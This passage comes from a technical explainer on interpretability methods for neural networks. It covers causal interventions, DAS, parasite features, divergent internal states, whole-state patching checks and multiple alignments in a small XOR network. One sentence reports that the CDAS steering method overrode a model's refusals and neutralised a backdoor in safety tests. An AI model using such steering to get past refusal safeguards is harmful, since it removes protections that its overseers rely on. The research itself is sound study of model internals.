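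Wu, Geiger and colleagues disagreed in a 2024 reply, arguing that the direction in which a network stores a variable need not be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore. A genuine direction can therefore include a part that has no effect by itself, so finding such a part does not show that the direction is an illusion.

The toy network for hierarchical equality supports their caution. Its base and source inputs gave the second neuron the same value, and copying the whole state did not change the answer, but patching along the 45-degree direction changed both the neuron and the answer. The network stores L along this direction, although the patch looks like an illusion. Other inputs show this, because the second neuron does change when both pairs of objects match or neither does.

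Parasite features differ from these illusions in several ways:

- The discriminative direction can hold information that the model uses for something else, as gender does for pronouns. It does not have to be disconnected from all outputs.
- The steering direction can be active on ordinary inputs, as verb number is, whereas a dormant direction is not.
- The two directions can concern different concepts, and they do not have to be perpendicular.

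Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the illusions as a special case of parasite features. They argue that the 2024 reply's defence does not cover parasite features in general, because a direction that joins two causally unrelated parts of a model cannot be faithful. Their argument depends heavily on what counts as unrelated, which they define only informally. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, but the carry does affect the tens digit, so the evidence against that feature has to come from the ablation, the geometry and the implausible variants.

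### States the network does not normally reach

An edit can also produce the right answer by creating an internal state that no ordinary input produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with two classes of input, A and B. The network has three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive, and it answers A if the sum of their outputs is positive. The edit adds the difference between the average A state and the average B state to the state of each B input.

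| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer from B to A, as intended. But the first edit does so through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. A test that checks only the answer would count this as a success. Neither edit uses training on answers, so even an intervention that cannot leak in the usual sense may work through a pathway the network does not normally use.

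Such a route may also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network so that unit 3 also moves it closer to a third answer, C. The edited network then gives the intended answer in one context and C in another. A transfer test can reveal this side effect only if it includes the second context.

Grant and colleagues found that edited states differed from natural ones for several common methods, including DAS, sparse autoencoders and adding average differences. The difference is often harmless. It may not affect later layers, or the edit may combine two familiar values in a new way without changing how the network processes either. The researchers have no reliable way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

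They tried to make edited states more natural by adding a penalty to the loss when the edited subspace is far from the average of natural states that already have the intended values of the variables. On artificial data with ten classes, training with the penalty alone reduced the distance between edited and natural states from 0.043 with ordinary DAS to 0.024, while IIA fell only from 98.1% to 97.7%. The penalty also improved transfer from one group of four classes to another. It is not yet known whether it does the same in a language model.

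A parasite feature can be present even when the patched state looks natural. In the gender example, the patch moved the sentence about a man to (0, 1). A sentence about keys could have this same state, since its subject is plural and has no gender. The state would therefore be within the network's normal range, even though a sentence about a man would not normally produce it.

### A part with a larger effect than the whole

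Comparing a learned effect with that of whole-state patching reveals some of these problems. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if one splits the state into perpendicular directions, the first-order effects of patching each direction add up to the effect of patching the whole state:

(g·d₁)(d₁·Δ) + … + (g·d_D)(d_D·Δ) = g·Δ

In the earlier example, the whole state had an effect of 1 and the halfway direction had an effect of 1.21, so the direction perpendicular to the halfway one must have an effect of −0.21. A direction can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the rest of the state moves the output the opposite way. A larger effect is therefore not evidence that the direction isolates the variable better.

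The measurements cover 90 tasks and fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. They were taken at the last internal state before the output, where copying the whole state is equivalent to replacing the input. In 1,124 combinations of model and task, a single direction had a clearly larger effect on the test pairs. DAS trained with cross-entropy produced such a direction in 1,096 of these combinations.

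When a task has only two possible answers, the largest possible excess depends mainly on the angle θ between the average change of the state and the direction to which the output responds:

largest effect / whole-state effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The median angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives 3.3.

IIA can hide this excess because it measures only whether the model gives the intended answer. DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching in 1,103 combinations in total, and in 317 of these both methods gave the intended answer on every test pair.

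Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested whether the excess survives on held-out data:

| What was new in the test | Combinations where a direction could exceed the whole state | DAS did so |
|---|---|---|
| Templates for indirect object identification | 13 | 13 |
| Prompts from *RAVEL* | 224 | 223 |
| Sentences with no strings from the training set | 196 | 172 |
| Grammatical constructions | 97 of 210 | 90 |
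| Templates for sentiment | 60 of 121 | 54 |

We can divide the effect of a direction into a part that all names or entities share and a part specific to each. On new entities, the specific part averages to zero, which is why held-out tests detect memorisation. The shared part remains, including any excess that affects every entity in the same way.

The last two rows show that larger changes can still be informative. In about half of those combinations, there was no longer a direction with a clearly larger effect than the whole state. The median effect of DAS fell to 0.45 of the whole-state effect on new constructions and to 0.83 on new sentiment templates.

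### Changing what training rewards

Most of this excess comes from cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the push towards the intended answer grows. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used squared error, with the effect of replacing the input as the target, and the learned effect at the last state was typically within 3% of that target.

The same target works less well in earlier layers, where any one location usually produces only part of the total effect, so training towards the total pushes the edit past what that location contributes. Using the whole-state effect at each location as the target instead removed most of the excess.

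*Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* introduces another objective, Concept DAS (CDAS), for steering, which means controlling a model's behaviour by editing its internal state. CDAS compares the edited model's probabilities for all possible next words with those the model gives on a counterfactual input. If the probabilities on the counterfactual input are 80% for "terrible" and 15% for "bad", the loss is lowest when the edited model gives the same probabilities. This is meant to reduce the overfitting and unnatural text that can result from maximising the probability of one answer.

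In two safety tests, CDAS overrode a model's refusals and neutralised a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) without much harm to the model's general usefulness. On AxBench, a large steering benchmark, it did not always outperform methods trained on preferences between answers.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that CDAS removes most of the excess at the last state, where its median effect was between 0.91 and 1.06 times the whole-state effect, depending on the model. It did much less to prevent effects at locations that the network doesn't seem to use. Of the 4,630 locations where whole-state patching had no clear effect, CDAS had a clear effect at 3,720 and cross-entropy at 4,300. The target for CDAS at these locations is still the output for the complete source input, whatever the location contributes. This matters for claims about where the model stores a variable, though it may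 not matter to someone who only wants to steer the model.

### A check in three steps

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that researchers report a learned effect together with the following comparison:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same location, either alone or as an addition to patching one other part of the sentence, whichever is larger.
2. Divide the learned effect by this number. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and not to the location.
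3. If whole-state patching has no clear effect but the learned edit does, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

They also recommend repeating the edit while holding attention fixed, so that later layers draw on the same positions in the text as before the edit. This shows whether the edit works by redirecting attention.

The table shows the results of the check on Qwen2.5-0.5B for reviews like "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." The numbers are averages over reviews with this template, scaled so that 1 is the effect of replacing the whole input.

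| Location | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Learned effect with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I" before "cherished", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.01 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

Whole-state patching shows that the network passes on only about a tenth of the total effect from "cherished" in layer 10, although the learned effect alone would suggest that this state carries almost all the information about sentiment. Nearly all of the learned edit's excess over patching disappears when attention is held fixed, so the edit mostly works by making later layers attend more to this word. At the last state, attention plays no part, and the excess comes from the geometry described above.

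The check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is right. In one example by Makelov and colleagues, Δ is (1, 0, 1) and g is (0, 2, 1), so the whole state has an effect of 1. Their illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also has an effect of 1, so the ratio is 1 and the check does not flag it. Conversely, a direction they judged faithful reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state. An effect larger than the whole state's is therefore a reason to discount the excess, but not to reject the direction.

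As in the equality task, the comparison is unsuitable for pairs whose intended answer differs from the source's answer. In the carry example, copying the whole state would give 29, but the intended answer is 81.

### Better scores from non-linear maps

The non-linear maps in the *MIB* shared task show why a higher score on held-out data can be hard to interpret. The team behind them extended DAS in two ways. One version passed the rotated state through a simple non-linear function, and the other added a small neural network during training. Arad and colleagues report these IIA scores for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers:

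| Variable | DAS | Simple non-linear function | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language of a city | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Position of the correct option | 77 | not reported | 81 |
| Carry in addition | 54 | 53 | not reported |

A private test would make it unlikely that the gains came from memorisation or tuning on the test set. But for *RAVEL*, where the gains were largest, the organisers list only one test set. Even a fully private test would not rule out a parasite feature, since the false link between food and sentiment also worked on new words.

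Two details favor a more positive reading. The *RAVEL* pairs also require other attributes to stay unchanged, so a direction that only pushes harder towards the source's answer should fail on many of them. The team used the small neural network only during training, so it could not have computed the variable during the test. Training with it could still have produced a different map, which either isolates the variable better or makes a stronger false link.

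Arad and colleagues ask for more controls for this reason. A useful one would be to train the same maps on implausible variables, such as the subject's gender determining the verb's number. If the maps improved on DAS as much with these variables as they do on *RAVEL*, their higher *RAVEL* scores would be weak evidence of better localisation.

### Which check exposes which problem

Each check exposes a different problem, and each can miss something:

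| Check | Problem it can expose | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The model does not need the subspace | The model works almost as well without it | A parasite feature whose steering direction the model needs |
| Geometry | The edit joins two unrelated directions | Inputs differ along one direction, and the output changes along another | Links in subspaces too large to map |
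| Whole-state comparison | Training inflated or created the effect | The learned effect is larger, or the whole state has none | A wrong direction with an effect of normal size |
| Implausible hypothesis | The method can fit almost anything | It succeeds on a variable the model cannot be using | Whether the result for the plausible variable is also false |

The gender example shows why one check is not enough. Its second coordinate controls the verb, so removing both coordinates would disrupt the model, and a researcher who relied on ablation might wrongly conclude that the model depends on a link between gender and number. Whole-state patching avoids this error, because the verb stays singular when the whole state comes from the sentence about a woman. For the carry, the whole-state comparison is unsuitable, but the ablation and the implausible variants are informative.

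### Several alignments for one network

Even an exhaustive test may leave more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for this checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are. Another checks whether only the first is true and whether only the second is.

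Méloux and colleagues used a network small enough to try every group of neurons. Two candidate algorithms each reached an IIA of 100% at several locations. Leakage cannot explain this, because they did not train an alignment map. Testing transfer within the task cannot distinguish the algorithms either, because two true-or-false inputs have only four combinations and no unseen ones remain.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this is a problem. Researchers who want to predict or control the network may be content with any explanation that lets them do so, but those who want to know which algorithm the network uses need further criteria. Finding only one alignment would not be enough, because even a unique alignment can be parasitic, as Sutter and colleagues point out.
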